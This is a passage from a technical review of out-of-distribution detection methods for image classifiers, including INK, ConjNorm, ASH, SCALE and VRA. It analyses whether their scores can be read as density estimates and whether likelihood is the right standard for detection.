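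GEM must sum over all classes to match the density, but the sum makes almost no difference to the results. With the WideResNets, using only the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean gives results within 0.25 points of GEM's. In these tests, the choice of distance matters far more than the exact density formula.

### INK: unit-length embeddings

Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, confine the activations to a bounded set instead of adding the missing term. Their method, INK (intrinsic likelihood), rescales each activation vector to length 1, which places it on the unit sphere. The rescaled vector u is the image's embedding.

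They assume that each class follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian for directions:

p(u|k) = C(κ) · exp(κ · μ_k·u)

Here μ_k is a unit vector pointing to the centre of class k, κ sets how tightly the class clusters around it, and C(κ) makes the density integrate to one over the sphere. All classes share the same κ. This is the exponential-family form with a constant h. A Gaussian with equal, uncorrelated variances also has a constant h when every a has length 1, as here, because its log h depends only on the length of a.

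With τ = 1/κ and K equally common classes, the density of an embedding is

p(u) = (C(1/τ)/K) · Σ_k exp(μ_k·u/τ)

The INK score is τ · log Σ_k exp(μ_k·u/τ), which is an energy score with logits μ_k·u and temperature τ. Taking the logarithm of p(u) and rearranging gives the theorem:

INK(u) = τ · log p(u) + τ · log(K/C(1/τ))

The last term is the same for every input, so INK and the density rank inputs identically. If the classes are not equally common, this still holds when each exponential is weighted by its class's share.

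The theorem holds only if the embeddings follow this mixture, and rescaling them does not guarantee that. INK's loss is still cross-entropy on the class probabilities, and different densities can give the same class probabilities. For example, suppose the embeddings lie on a circle and the two class centres are (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.87, 0.5). Moving both centres down by 1 gives (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5), which also have length 1. Every embedding keeps the same class probabilities, but the density moves from the upper half of the circle to the lower half.

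When training on CIFAR, Burapacheep and Li update the centres as moving averages of the embeddings, which should keep each centre near its class and rule out such a mismatch. The correspondence with the density therefore depends on both the loss and how they update the centres.

The assumed spread is also unrealistic. The CIFAR networks train with τ = 0.1, so κ is 10. With 512 dimensions, the width of a ResNet-34's penultimate layer, a von Mises-Fisher class with κ = 10 covers the sphere almost evenly. The average cosine similarity between an embedding and its class centre would be about 0.02, and even with 128 dimensions it would be only 0.08. No classifier could reliably distinguish 100 classes that overlap so much. But a linear classifier on the normalised features classifies 74.28% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, so the real classes must be much more tightly clustered than κ = 10 implies.

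Burapacheep and Li also use a different temperature at test time, 0.05, which they chose using ID images with added speckle noise. The theorem requires the temperature that describes the embeddings, and changing it can change the ranking. For example, an embedding with a similarity of 0.80 to two centres scores higher at τ = 0.1 than one with a similarity of 0.85 to a single centre (0.87 against 0.85), but lower at τ = 0.05 (0.83 against 0.85). This assumes that there are only a few classes and that all other similarities are near zero. Such reversals may be rare, since the score at either temperature mostly reflects the similarity to the nearest centre. INK may therefore approximate the density ranking well without satisfying the theorem exactly.

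### INK's results against ASH

INK requires training with a new loss, so it is not post-hoc. Burapacheep and Li train the CIFAR networks for 500 epochs. For ImageNet, they start from a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which draws images of the same class together, and fine-tune it for 100 epochs. Classification accuracy stays close to that of ordinary training. On ImageNet, it is 76.55% with INK and 76.15% with ordinary training.

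The paper criticises ASH as a heuristic that "lacks a rigorous likelihood interpretation" and uses it as the main competitor. The table gives AUROC on OpenOOD test sets, and its only near-OOD set for ImageNet is NINCO.

| Training data and network | OOD sets | Energy | ASH-B | INK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Far | 89.92% | 94.54% | 96.78% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Near | 79.70% | 83.44% | 86.42% |
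| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Far | 78.65% | 51.56% | 89.11% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Near | 66.02% | 52.52% | 84.55% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Far | 77.20% | 80.75% | 85.30% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Near | 79.39% | 77.31% | 79.27% |

INK beats ASH in every row. On the ResNet-50, it lowers the FPR95 from 19.52% to 15.27% on the far-OOD sets and from 52.99% to 48.15% on NINCO. It also beats ASH when some classes have only half their training images. In that test on CIFAR-10, the far-OOD FPR95 is 19.48% for INK and 40.15% for ASH.

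However, the ASH figures come from ASH-B at p = 90. ASH-S and SCALE did better than this version in tests by Xu and colleagues, and INK's far-OOD AUROC on the ResNet-50 is only about 0.3 points above those of ASH-S and SCALE. On NINCO, INK leads SCALE by about one point. Other methods do better than INK in some tests. On ViT-B/16, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance reaches 92.60% on the far-OOD sets without retraining, and on CIFAR-100 the plain energy score is slightly better on near-OOD images.

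These results do not show that INK outperforms ASH because its score is a likelihood. INK changes both the network and the score, so its advantage could come from the training. CIDER trains similar unit-length embeddings but scores images by their distance to training images, and its far-OOD AUROC on the ResNet-50 is only 92.00%. This suggests that the score matters, although CIDER's training also differs by adding a term that pushes the class centres apart. A clearer test would score INK's own embeddings by their similarity to the nearest centre alone. If that worked as well, the sum over classes that makes the score a likelihood would be unnecessary.

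The criticism of ASH is accurate, because Djurisic and colleagues derive no density from their rule, but it applies equally to the plain energy score of an ordinary classifier. Burapacheep and Li prove this themselves by multiplying the joint density of images and classes by an arbitrary function of the image, which changes the energy but not the posterior.

### ConjNorm: fitting a wider family after training

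Peng and colleagues instead keep the trained network and look for a family of densities that suits its activations. Their method, ConjNorm, starts from a theorem that any regular exponential family can be written with a Bregman divergence, a generalised distance derived from a convex function φ:

d(a, μ) = φ(a) − φ(μ) − (a − μ)·∇φ(μ)

With φ(a) = ½‖a‖², this is half the ordinary squared distance. ConjNorm uses φ(a) = ½‖a‖_q², where ‖a‖_q = (Σ_j |a_j|^q)^(1/q), and lets q vary. The estimated density is

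p(a) = (1/K) · Σ_k exp(−d(a, μ_k))/Φ_k

where μ_k is the centre of class k and Φ_k is the integral of exp(−d(a, μ_k)) over all activation vectors. Apart from this constant, each term is an exponential of a linear function of a multiplied by exp(−½‖a‖_q²). In the notation of the general condition, log h(a) is therefore −½‖a‖_q². At q = 2, this gives Gaussian classes with uncorrelated activations of equal variance.

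The original theorem also contains a factor that depends on a. Peng and colleagues treat it as a constant, which is correct in the Gaussian case but not justified for other values of q. Dividing by Φ_k still gives a valid density, but its class averages may not equal the centres μ_k.

Because Φ_k is an integral over hundreds or thousands of dimensions, ConjNorm estimates it from a sample of about a tenth of the training activations:

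Φ_k ≈ (1/n) · Σ_i exp(−d(a_i, μ_k))/p_o(a_i)

This technique, importance sampling, is unbiased if the sample is drawn from p_o. Peng and colleagues take p_o to be uniform over the training data, but training activations come from the ID distribution, whose density is the unknown quantity. With a constant p_o, the formula estimates the average of exp(−d) over ID activations, up to a factor, rather than the integral. The claim that the estimator is unbiased therefore does not hold for the density's normalising constant.

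On the older test suites, ConjNorm nevertheless detects OOD images much better than GEM. The table's ASH results for the DenseNets are for the ASH-S variant. Peng and colleagues do not include ASH in their ResNet-50 comparison, so the ASH result for ResNet-50 is the ASH-S figure from Djurisic and colleagues.

| Training data and network | GEM FPR95 | ASH FPR95 | ConjNorm FPR95 | ConjNorm AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
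| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | 29.56% | 15.05% | 13.92% | 97.15% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 49.31% | 41.40% | 28.27% | 92.50% |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 59.39% | 38.67% | 37.04% | 89.98% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 58.95% | 22.80% | 26.49% | 93.11% |

The ConjNorm paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 13.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 28.19 points on ImageNet over the best existing method, which in both cases is a nearest-neighbour detector. On the ResNet-50, ConjNorm improves on ReAct by only 5 points, and ASH-S is better than ConjNorm. Adding ASH to ConjNorm lowers FPR95 on MobileNetV2 from 37.04% to 28.31%, so the fitted density alone is not the best score available from those activations.

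ConjNorm's success is also weak evidence that it has found the right density. Peng and colleagues choose q using Tiny ImageNet as OOD data, and get about 1.7 for CIFAR-100 and 3 for the ImageNet ResNet-50. This selects a density for how well its score separates ID from OOD data, and that density may not be the one that best describes ID activations. To find the best density estimate, they could have chosen the q that makes held-out ID activations most probable, which requires no OOD data.

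## Whether a shaped score can be a density estimate

A classifier's plain energy score S ranks inputs by density only if the missing factor h(a) and an arbitrary linear term happen to cancel. Shaping changes the score further, so reading SCALE or ASH as a likelihood needs a separate argument. Three tests check whether the score can be normalised into a density, whether it has the density's level sets, and whether it accounts for how shaping stretches or collapses the space of activations. The derivations in these tests apply elementary calculus to the published formulas, and only the theorems and measurements credited to a named author come from papers.

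### Normalisation

A density integrates to one. If activations lie in a bounded set and a score S′ is bounded there, exp(S′) has a finite integral Z, and exp(S′)/Z is a density. Pixel values are bounded, so a network's activations are too, and plain energy, SCALE and ASH all meet this condition. Because −S also meets it, the condition shows only that a score defines some density, which need not be the density of ID data.

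Peng and colleagues treat exp(z_k) as the unnormalised density of class k and write Φ_k for its integral. They say that plain energy tracks the log-density if and only if Φ_k is the same for every class. But the network's own logits define this density. On a bounded set, subtracting log Φ_k from each constant b_k would satisfy the condition, and this would change the classifier's predictions without adding any information about how common an input is.

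The test rules out more scores if activations have no upper limit. Plain energy then fails it unless every weight in W is negative. If any weight is positive, replacing the exponential with another increasing function doesn't help. A density can exceed a value c only in a region of volume at most 1/c, because otherwise it would integrate to more than one. But if a weight W_kj is positive, the logit z_k exceeds any given value throughout a region of infinite volume where activation j is much larger than the others.

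Shaping does not remove this region. After a ReLU, SCALE's ratio r lies between 1 and 1/(1 − p), with p written as a fraction, so scaling changes how fast a logit grows but not whether it grows. Pruning keeps the largest activations, which cause the problem.

Limiting the activations makes the integral finite but leaves the density with an implausible shape. Plain energy is a convex function of a, so if every activation lies between 0 and M, the score is highest at a corner, where each activation is either 0 or M. SCALE has a similar defect because its ratio r is constant along any line from the origin, so a positive logit keeps growing until the line reaches the boundary. Real activations are rarely that extreme. In the ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues used for ReAct, 99% of ID activations were below 2.25. Liu and colleagues call the energy score "non-probabilistic" despite their claim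 about density.

### Level sets

Detection requires only ranking inputs by density, not knowing the density values. Burapacheep and Li call their INK score equivalent to the log-likelihood in this sense.

Plain energy and SCALE cannot both rank inputs by density, because SCALE gives different scores to inputs with equal energy whenever their r differs. In the earlier example, two images with a largest logit of 5 had SCALE scores of about 61 and 20. The two methods' AUROCs on the same images also differ, so they must rank some pairs differently.

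The same reasoning applies to the percentile p. Xu and colleagues report a different near-OOD AUROC at each of seven percentiles, so at most one of those seven versions of SCALE can rank by density. They used OpenOOD's validation images to help choose p = 85. Validation on those images measures how well the score separates ID from OOD images, not how well it fits the ID density.

For ranking, SCALE's score is nearly the same as e^r · z_max, where z_max is the largest original logit. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the largest logit's share of the energy score never falls as r grows, assuming that the constants b are zero and the largest logit is positive. In their measurements on a ResNet-50, scaling raised the average share from 97.6% to about 100% for ID images and from 92.3% to about 99.9% for OOD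 images. The sum over classes, which makes the energy score resemble the log-density of a mixture, therefore contributes almost nothing after scaling.

Pruning has a different problem, which is that ASH-P gives the same score to any two vectors that differ only in the activations it removes. At p = 80, (4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) get the same score, although a network that normally activates most of its units might never produce the second vector on an ID image. ASH-P could rank inputs by density only if the density stayed constant as the removed activations varied between zero and the cut-off. At p = 90 in a ResNet-50, about 1,843 activations would have to be spread uniformly over this range.

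Percentiles measured by Sun and colleagues suggest that low activations are not uniformly distributed. In their ResNet-50, 90% of ID activations were below 1.00 and 65% were below 0.50. So about 72% of the activations below 1.00 were also below 0.50, compared with 50% under a uniform distribution. This is only indirect evidence, because the percentiles pool all images while ASH computes a cut-off for each image.

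ASH-S retains slightly more information because the removed activations still affect its scaling factor through their sum. Its score can rank inputs by density only if the density also depends on those activations through their sum alone.

A shaped score might still be readable as a likelihood if plain energy does not track the density. Shaping might then correct some of the energy score's mistakes and bring its ranking closer to the density's.

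### Change of variables

SCALE can also be treated as a map that moves each activation vector a to T(a) = e^r · a. Suppose that the energy score is the log-density of the scaled vectors, up to a constant. To recover the density of the original vectors, we have to account for how much the map stretches space around each point:

log p(a) = S(e^r · a) + log |det J| + constant

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of T. Its determinant is the factor by which T multiplies a small volume. Differentiating e^r · a gives

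J = e^r · (I + a(∇r)ᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and ∇r is the vector of derivatives of r. By a standard rule for determinants,

det J = e^(Dr) · (1 + a·∇r)

The product a·∇r measures how r changes when all activations grow in proportion. Such growth multiplies Q and Q_p by the same number, so r does not change and the product is zero. The result is

log |det J| = D · r

This holds wherever the set of top activations stays the same under a small change in *a*, which is everywhere except on boundaries of zero volume.

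We can check this on a network with two activations. If a = (3, 1) and only the first counts as a top activation, then r = 4/3 and ∇r = (−1/9, 1/3). So a·∇r = −1/3 + 1/3 = 0, and the map multiplies small areas around a by e^(8/3), or about 14.4.

SCALE leaves out the correction term. In a ResNet-50, D is 2,048, so a difference of 0.1 in r changes that term by about 205 nats (units of natural logarithm), or a factor of about 10⁸⁹ in density.

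Like SCALE's scaling, the omitted term raises the scores of images with a larger r, but by much more. Suppose an image has a largest logit of 17 and r = 2.83, so that e^r is 16.9 and the scaled logit is about 287. Raising r by 0.1 adds about 30 to the scaled logit and 205 to the omitted term. This increase in r would make up for a drop of about 10% in the original logit under SCALE, and about 74% if the omitted term were included.

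Giving r so much more weight would probably make detection worse. At p = 95, where r varies more between images, SCALE already does worse on near-OOD images than the unshaped energy score. The corrected score, S(e^r · a) + D · r, would still be easy to test, because SCALE already computes every quantity it needs.

The formula also covers a newer variant. Kim and colleagues compute the ratio from absolute values and subtract a penalty λA, where A is the share of the contributions to the largest logit that lower it:

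A = C_n / (C_p + C_n)

C_p is the sum of the contributions that raise the largest logit, and C_n is the total size of those that lower it. If the constants b are zero, multiplying all activations by the same positive number changes neither the ratio nor A. The missing correction is therefore D times the new exponent, r_abs − λA, wherever the predicted class and the set of top activations stay fixed.

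Pruning has no such correction because its map cannot be reversed. At p = 90, ASH-P sends all the vectors that share the same 205 surviving activations to a single point, whatever the other 1,843 activations were. The density of the original vector is

p(a) = p(survivors) · p(removed activations | survivors)

and pruning discards everything needed to compute the second factor. Even a perfect density estimate for the survivors could rank the original vectors correctly only if the second factor never changed the order.

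Rules that apply one curve g to every activation fall between these cases. If g is strictly increasing, the correction is the sum of log g′(a_j) over all units. The curves of ReAct and VRA-P have flat parts, where g′ is zero, so they too map different vectors to the same output.

### The scaling ratio as a test statistic

A different justification would treat r as a test statistic, a number computed from an image's activations to decide between two hypotheses, here that the image is ID or that it is OOD. Both hypotheses come from the rectified-Gaussian model of Xu and colleagues, which assumes a higher μ/σ for ID images. Under this model, a low r is evidence that an image is OOD.

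However, evidence for one hypothesis over another is not a density. The following table assumes typical ID images have μ/σ = 1 and keeps σ at 1. It gives each image's expected ratio r at p = 85 and its expected log-likelihood under the ID model, relative to a typical ID image. For an activation of exactly zero, the likelihood uses its probability instead of a density.

| μ/σ of the image | r | exp(r) | Log-likelihood under the ID model |
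|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.26 | 9.6 | −14 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 16.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.77 | 43.3 | −1,131 |

The image in the last row is by far the least probable under the ID model, yet SCALE gives it the largest factor. Using r makes sense if OOD images always have a lower μ/σ than ID images, but r does not measure how well an image fits the ID distribution.

Even for deciding between the two hypotheses, r is not the best statistic under the model's own assumptions. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best test uses the ratio of the two likelihoods. Xu and colleagues assume equal widths for ID and OOD activations. With γ for μ/σ and n₀ for the number of activations equal to zero, the logarithm of the ratio is

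n₀ · log(Φ(−γ_ID)/Φ(−γ_OOD)) + (γ_ID − γ_OOD) · Q/σ − (D − n₀)(γ_ID² − γ_OOD²)/2

Whether a shaped score can be a density estimate depends on the total activation Q and the number of zeros. The ratio r does not depend on the absolute size of Q, which would make sense only if the overall strength of the activations varied between images for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

The model also predicts much better detection than SCALE achieves. With 2,048 independent activations and μ/σ = 1, r would have a standard deviation of about 0.04 between images. The gap between the first two rows of the table is about 15 times as large, so r alone would separate such images almost perfectly. Even if μ/σ were 0.9 for OOD images, the AUROC would be about 98%, whereas SCALE averages about 90% on the OpenOOD sets with a ResNet-50. Either the units are far from independent or μ/σ varies considerably within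 the ID and OOD sets.

Measurements on other networks weaken the case further. The condition on μ/σ failed in three of the four OpenOOD setups that Guglielmo and Masana checked. Kim and colleagues plotted the ratio r for ImageNet and five OOD sets. In a ResNet-50, r was clearly larger for ID images, but in ViT-B/16 and Swin-B it did not separate ID from OOD images and was sometimes larger for OOD images.

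Using absolute values restores the intended pattern in some of these networks. For the activations (5, 3, 1, −1, −4) at p = 60, the ratio rises from 4/8 = 0.5 to 14/9 ≈ 1.56. Kim and colleagues found that this version separates ID from OOD images in the expected direction in ViT-B/16, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B. They link this to OOD activations having heavier tails on both sides of zero, so that a few extreme values make up more of the total. This suggests that r is better modeled as a detector of heavy tails than in terms of μ/σ.

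Two other networks fit this account less well. In DeiT3-B, the absolute-value ratio separated the groups less clearly than the original ratio did, and in BEiTv2-B the groups nearly coincided. Kim and colleagues still report better detection on both networks than with original SCALE, so separation in r cannot be the only reason scaling helps.

Justifying the full score also requires explaining how SCALE combines r with the logits. SCALE ranks images roughly by r + log z_max. If the two quantities were independent within the ID set and within the OOD set, the best combination would add their log-likelihood ratios. SCALE's sum gives the same ranking only if each log-likelihood ratio is linear in its own quantity and both have the same positive slope. A logistic regression that predicts whether an image is ID from r and log z_max would measure these slopes. If the two coefficients were equal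 across several networks and OOD sets, the result would support SCALE's formula; if they differed, the formula would be at best a convenient approximation.

### Shaping as a correction for the missing term

Shaping might instead compensate for h(a), the part of the density that plain energy leaves out. For example, suppose that one class has its centre at (4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0) and that its activations follow independent Gaussians with variance 1. The correct logit has the centre as its weight vector and a bias of −30. The other classes are too far away to matter, so the energy score equals this logit. The table compares three vectors, with p = 80 for SCALE and ASH-P and a limit of 4 for ReAct.

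| Vector | Log-density relative to the centre | Energy | SCALE | ASH-P | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class centre | 0 | 30 | 701 | 2 | 30 |
| Concentrated: (8, 8, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | −22 | 44 | 228 | 34 | 12 |
| Twice the centre | −30 | 90 | 1,432 | 34 | 46 |

Plain energy ranks the concentrated vector above the class centre, although the concentrated vector has a much lower density. SCALE and ReAct correct this mistake, but ASH-P does not. All four scores still rank the vector twice as long as the centre above the centre. SCALE cannot correct that mistake because r is the same for both vectors. In a Gaussian model, the missing term is quadratic and eventually outweighs the linear logits along any line from the origin. Multiplying the activations by a factor that does not depend on their overall size cannot reproduce this effect.

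The example shows that shaping can bring a score closer to the density, but not that it does so in a trained network. A proof for SCALE would have to show that the missing term, including any arbitrary linear part, depends on the activations almost entirely through the ratio r and the largest logit z_max. Two images with the same values of both would then have nearly the same missing term, even if different units were active.

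*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* comes close to this kind of argument. It moves unusual feature values into a range typical of the training data before computing the energy score. But it justifies using the energy score by describing it as "provably aligned with the density of inputs". If that were exactly true, moving the features would break the alignment whenever it changed how inputs rank. The resulting score can be coherently read as a likelihood only if the original energy score is wrong in a way that moving the features corrects, and this needs a separate proof.

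A more direct approach is to fit the correction. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) models the density of the activations as

p(a) ∝ exp(−E(a)) · q(a)

Here q is a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, with a shared covariance matrix. E is a neural network that learns to correct the mixture's errors, using only ID data. The mixture is meant to detect distant OOD inputs, and the correction to improve detection of closer ones. Unlike SCALE's factor, E can respond to the size of the activations and to which units are active.

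Such a model would also let us measure what shaping does. After fitting it on ID activations, we could estimate the missing term by subtracting the classifier's energy score from the fitted log-density, then check how much of that term r and z_max predict on held-out images. A simpler check would be to compare how the scores rank images. If shaping works by correcting the density, the shaped score's ranking should match the fitted density's more closely than plain energy's does, including among ID images alone.

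This test depends on how accurate the fitted density is. In a two-dimensional example, Peng and colleagues show that the Gaussian-based GEM score follows the density of two Gaussian clusters well but departs from it visibly when the data mix a Gaussian with a gamma distribution. A disagreement could therefore come from the fitted model rather than from shaping. Fitting several kinds of model and giving most weight to those that assign the highest likelihood to held-out ID activations would help.

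### Shaping as an approximate density ratio

The remaining candidate has the most support in published derivations. VRA's best rule adds λ · (1 − p_OOD(a)/p_ID(a)) to each activation, where the densities are those of single activation values. When the two densities are similar, 1 − p_OOD/p_ID is close to log(p_ID/p_OOD), so VRA adds approximately λ times a log-density ratio. If a value is 1.1 times as common on OOD images as on ID images, both expressions are about −0.10, but if it is three times as common, they are −2.00 and −1.10.

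If the units were independent, the sum of these logarithms would be the log-density ratio of the whole vector. But VRA passes the shaped activations through the last layer, which multiplies each correction by the weight W_kj. A unit with a large weight counts for more than its evidence justifies, and a negative weight makes evidence that an image is familiar lower the logit. The shaped energy score is a density ratio only if the weights do not change the ranking. Comparing its ranking with that of the unweighted sum of the log-ratios, computed from the same histograms, would show how much the weights change it.

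*VRA* reports two experiments that support the idea that the ratio is informative. The first estimated the two densities from histograms of all the ID and OOD data, and the second used histograms of a random 1% of the data. Both versions detected OOD images almost perfectly. They need examples of the OOD data in advance, so they are not usable detectors, but they show how well the theoretical rule can work when the densities are known.

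VRA+ is closer to the theoretical rule than VRA-P and also does better on average. It adds a constant to the middle range of activations, which VRA-P leaves unchanged. This lowers the average FPR95 from 17.74% to 15.85% on CIFAR-10, from 47.12% to 43.34% on CIFAR-100 and from 25.49% to 23.31% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. VRA+ has one more setting to tune, which may account for part of the gain. With the CIFAR-100 network, however, it raises the FPR95 on LSUN-Crop from 10.73% to 19.82%.

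The information-theoretic framework of Mondal and colleagues also uses the density ratio, in the gradient they follow to find the best rule, but the resulting curve is not itself a ratio. In their main Gaussian example, ID activations have mean −0.5 and OOD activations have mean 0.5, both with standard deviation 0.5. The log-density ratio of OOD to ID is 4a, which rises steadily with the activation a. The average shaped value rises for small positive activations and falls for large ones, so two activations that provide very different amounts of evidence can have the same average shaped value. The best rule in their simulations always included some random noise, while the rule they use in practice is deterministic.

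Nobody appears to have derived the ASH or SCALE score from a density ratio. A derivation would need explicit ID and OOD distributions of whole activation vectors, because both methods treat the same activation value differently in different images. It would then have to show that the ratio of these distributions ranks vectors in the same order as the shaped score.

A second network, trained to distinguish ID activation vectors from those of a particular OOD set, could test this without a formula for either distribution. Its log-odds would estimate the log-density ratio up to a constant, so if the shaped score also tracks that ratio, the two should rank held-out vectors in much the same way. Repeating the test with several OOD sets would show whether the agreement holds generally or only for one kind of OOD data.

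## Whether likelihood is the right standard for detection

GEM, INK and ConjNorm rest on the assumption that a detector should rank inputs by their density under the ID distribution. ASH and SCALE have no derivation showing that their scores do this, which is a weakness only if detection requires ranking by density.

### The case for likelihood

Burapacheep and Li argue that the likelihood is an ideal score because OOD data by definition differ from ID data in their density. This definition implies that the two densities differ somewhere, but not that the OOD data lie where the ID density is low.

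A better argument for likelihood is that, with a density threshold, a detector accepts the smallest region by volume that contains 95% of the ID data. Any part removed from this region would have to be replaced by points of lower density, which take up more volume for the same probability. Nobody has proved a comparable result for SCALE.

A likelihood also comes with assumptions that researchers can check without OOD images. A good density model assigns high likelihood to held-out ID data, so they can compare two models using only that data. For example, INK's assumption about how widely each class spreads turned out to be unrealistic. Researchers can't use held-out ID data to choose SCALE's percentile in the same way, because SCALE doesn't model how ID data are distributed.

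### Higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images

The best-known evidence against likelihood as a standard for detection comes from generative models, which learn the density of whole images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, an invertible network that computes an exact density for every image. They reported results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

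| Training data | Held-out images of the same kind | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the model's log-density is that much higher for an image of a house number than for a new photograph of the kind it was trained on.

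Nalisnick and colleagues found the problem in two other types of generative model besides Glow, and it isn't confined to a few outliers. Averaging five separately trained Glow models did not remove it. But a Glow model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers, so the problem is not symmetric.

They explain the asymmetry by comparing pixel statistics. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a simplified Glow model that stretches space equally for every image, they approximate the difference in average log-likelihood as

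(12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²) / (2σ²)

The numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in each of the three colour channels. The α's depend on the trained weights, and σ² is the variance of the model's Gaussian noise. The expression can't be negative, so no choice of weights would reverse the gap, as far as the approximation holds. Making images greyer reduces their variance, and this raised their likelihood as predicted.

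These results concern estimated densities, so they leave open whether the true density would fail too. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, mention concurrent work that attributes the failures to estimation error, assuming that the ID and OOD distributions do not overlap. They are sceptical of that assumption, because adding slight Gaussian noise to the images makes both densities positive everywhere. But with slight noise, the true CIFAR-10 density could still be tiny on every house-number image. Their main argument doesn't depend on whether the distributions overlap, because it applies even to a perfect density.

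### The same data in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, with unlimited data, an anomaly detector's classification of an input should not depend on how the input is encoded. If an invertible function converts one encoding into another, both contain the same information about the object, so the object should be anomalous in both or in neither.

Densities violate this principle. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it falls where a new encoding stretches space and rises where the encoding compresses it. Suppose an input is a number between 0 and 1, and a new encoding stretches the lower half of this range to eight times its width.

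| | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ID inputs | 80% | 20% |
| ID density before stretching | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| ID density after stretching | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Share of OOD inputs | 20% | 80% |
| OOD density before stretching | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| OOD density after stretching | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| ID density / OOD density, before and after | 4 | 0.25 |

The stretching reverses the order of the ID densities without making any input more or less common. It divides the two densities by the same number, so their ratio stays the same.

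Le Lan and Dinh prove that re-encoding the inputs with an invertible map can produce almost any density ranking. For any continuous score with a positive lower bound, and any ID density that is positive on a convex space, there is an invertible encoding in which the density of each input equals its score. Another encoding makes the density uniform, which gives no ranking. Fixing the overall distribution, say to a standard Gaussian, does not solve the problem in two or more dimensions, because an invertible map can swap the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier while leaving the distribution unchanged.

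The argument carries over to activation vectors. An invertible linear map would preserve their ranking by density, because it stretches space equally everywhere. But suppose that a network with positive activations squared each of its 2,048 activations and took the square roots just before the last layer. Its predictions would be the same, but the log-density of an activation vector would fall by Σ_j log(2a_j), where a_j is the jth activation before squaring. If one vector's activations were all 10% larger than another's, its log-density would fall by 195 nats more. The ranking of activation vectors by density therefore depends on the choice of representation.

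Le Lan and Dinh accept that nobody picks encodings to mislead a detector, but point out that cameras, image formats and downsampling all transform the input in ways that nobody chose for anomaly detection. They do not rule out density-based detection, but conclude that it needs explicit prior knowledge. A researcher who has good reasons for a particular representation can still use density in it, but the argument for the detector then depends largely on those reasons.

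### The best test for a known alternative

The ratio in the table is also what a detector should use when the OOD distribution is known. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, among all detectors that accept 95% of ID inputs, the one that accepts the fewest OOD inputs thresholds

p_in(x) / p_out(x)

where p_in and p_out are the ID and OOD densities. To see why, suppose that this detector accepts inputs with a ratio above t. A rival that accepts equally many ID inputs must give up some region where the ratio is above t and accept an equally probable region where it is below t. The new region contains at least as many OOD inputs for the same number of ID inputs, so the rival can't do better.

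Ranking inputs by ID density alone can give exactly the wrong order. Suppose ID and OOD inputs both follow normal distributions with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for ID inputs and 0.1 for OOD inputs.

| x | p_in(x) | p_out(x) | p_in/p_out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 3.989 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.397 | 2.420 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.381 | 0.044 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 0.242 | below 10⁻²¹ | about 3 × 10²⁰ |

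The ID density peaks at 0, but the OOD density there is ten times higher. The ratio of ID to OOD density rises with distance from 0 while the ID density falls, so the two scores rank all inputs in opposite orders. The ratio has an AUROC of 93.7%, while the ID density has an AUROC of 6.3% even though it is known perfectly. When each test is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, the ratio test accepts 53% of OOD inputs and the density test accepts practically all of them.

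The arrangement is the same as in the Glow experiment, where the OOD data had a similar mean to the ID data and a smaller spread. If the ID data stayed the same but the OOD standard deviation were 10 instead of 0.1, the ID density would rank inputs exactly as the ratio does and would also reach 93.7%.

A common fix is to test for typicality, which means rejecting inputs whose log-density is far above or below the ID average. In the example with the narrow OOD distribution, this raises the AUROC from 6.3% to about 78%. That is still below the best possible value, and Le Lan and Dinh show that typicality depends on the encoding too.

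### What a density score assumes about OOD data

A density detector implicitly assumes that OOD data is uniform noise. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that ranking images by p_in is equivalent to using the best possible classifier between ID images and uniform noise. That classifier ranks images by p_in/p_out, and dividing by p_out doesn't change the ranking when p_out is the same everywhere. The paper argues that a classifier trained to recognise noise can't be expected to be good at detecting photographs of other classes. The equivalence may also explain why Glow gave constant images the highest likelihood, since they are about as unlike noise as an image can be.

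Data that are uniform in one encoding are generally not uniform in another. Choosing a representation for a density detector therefore implicitly means choosing the OOD distribution against which the detector is optimal.

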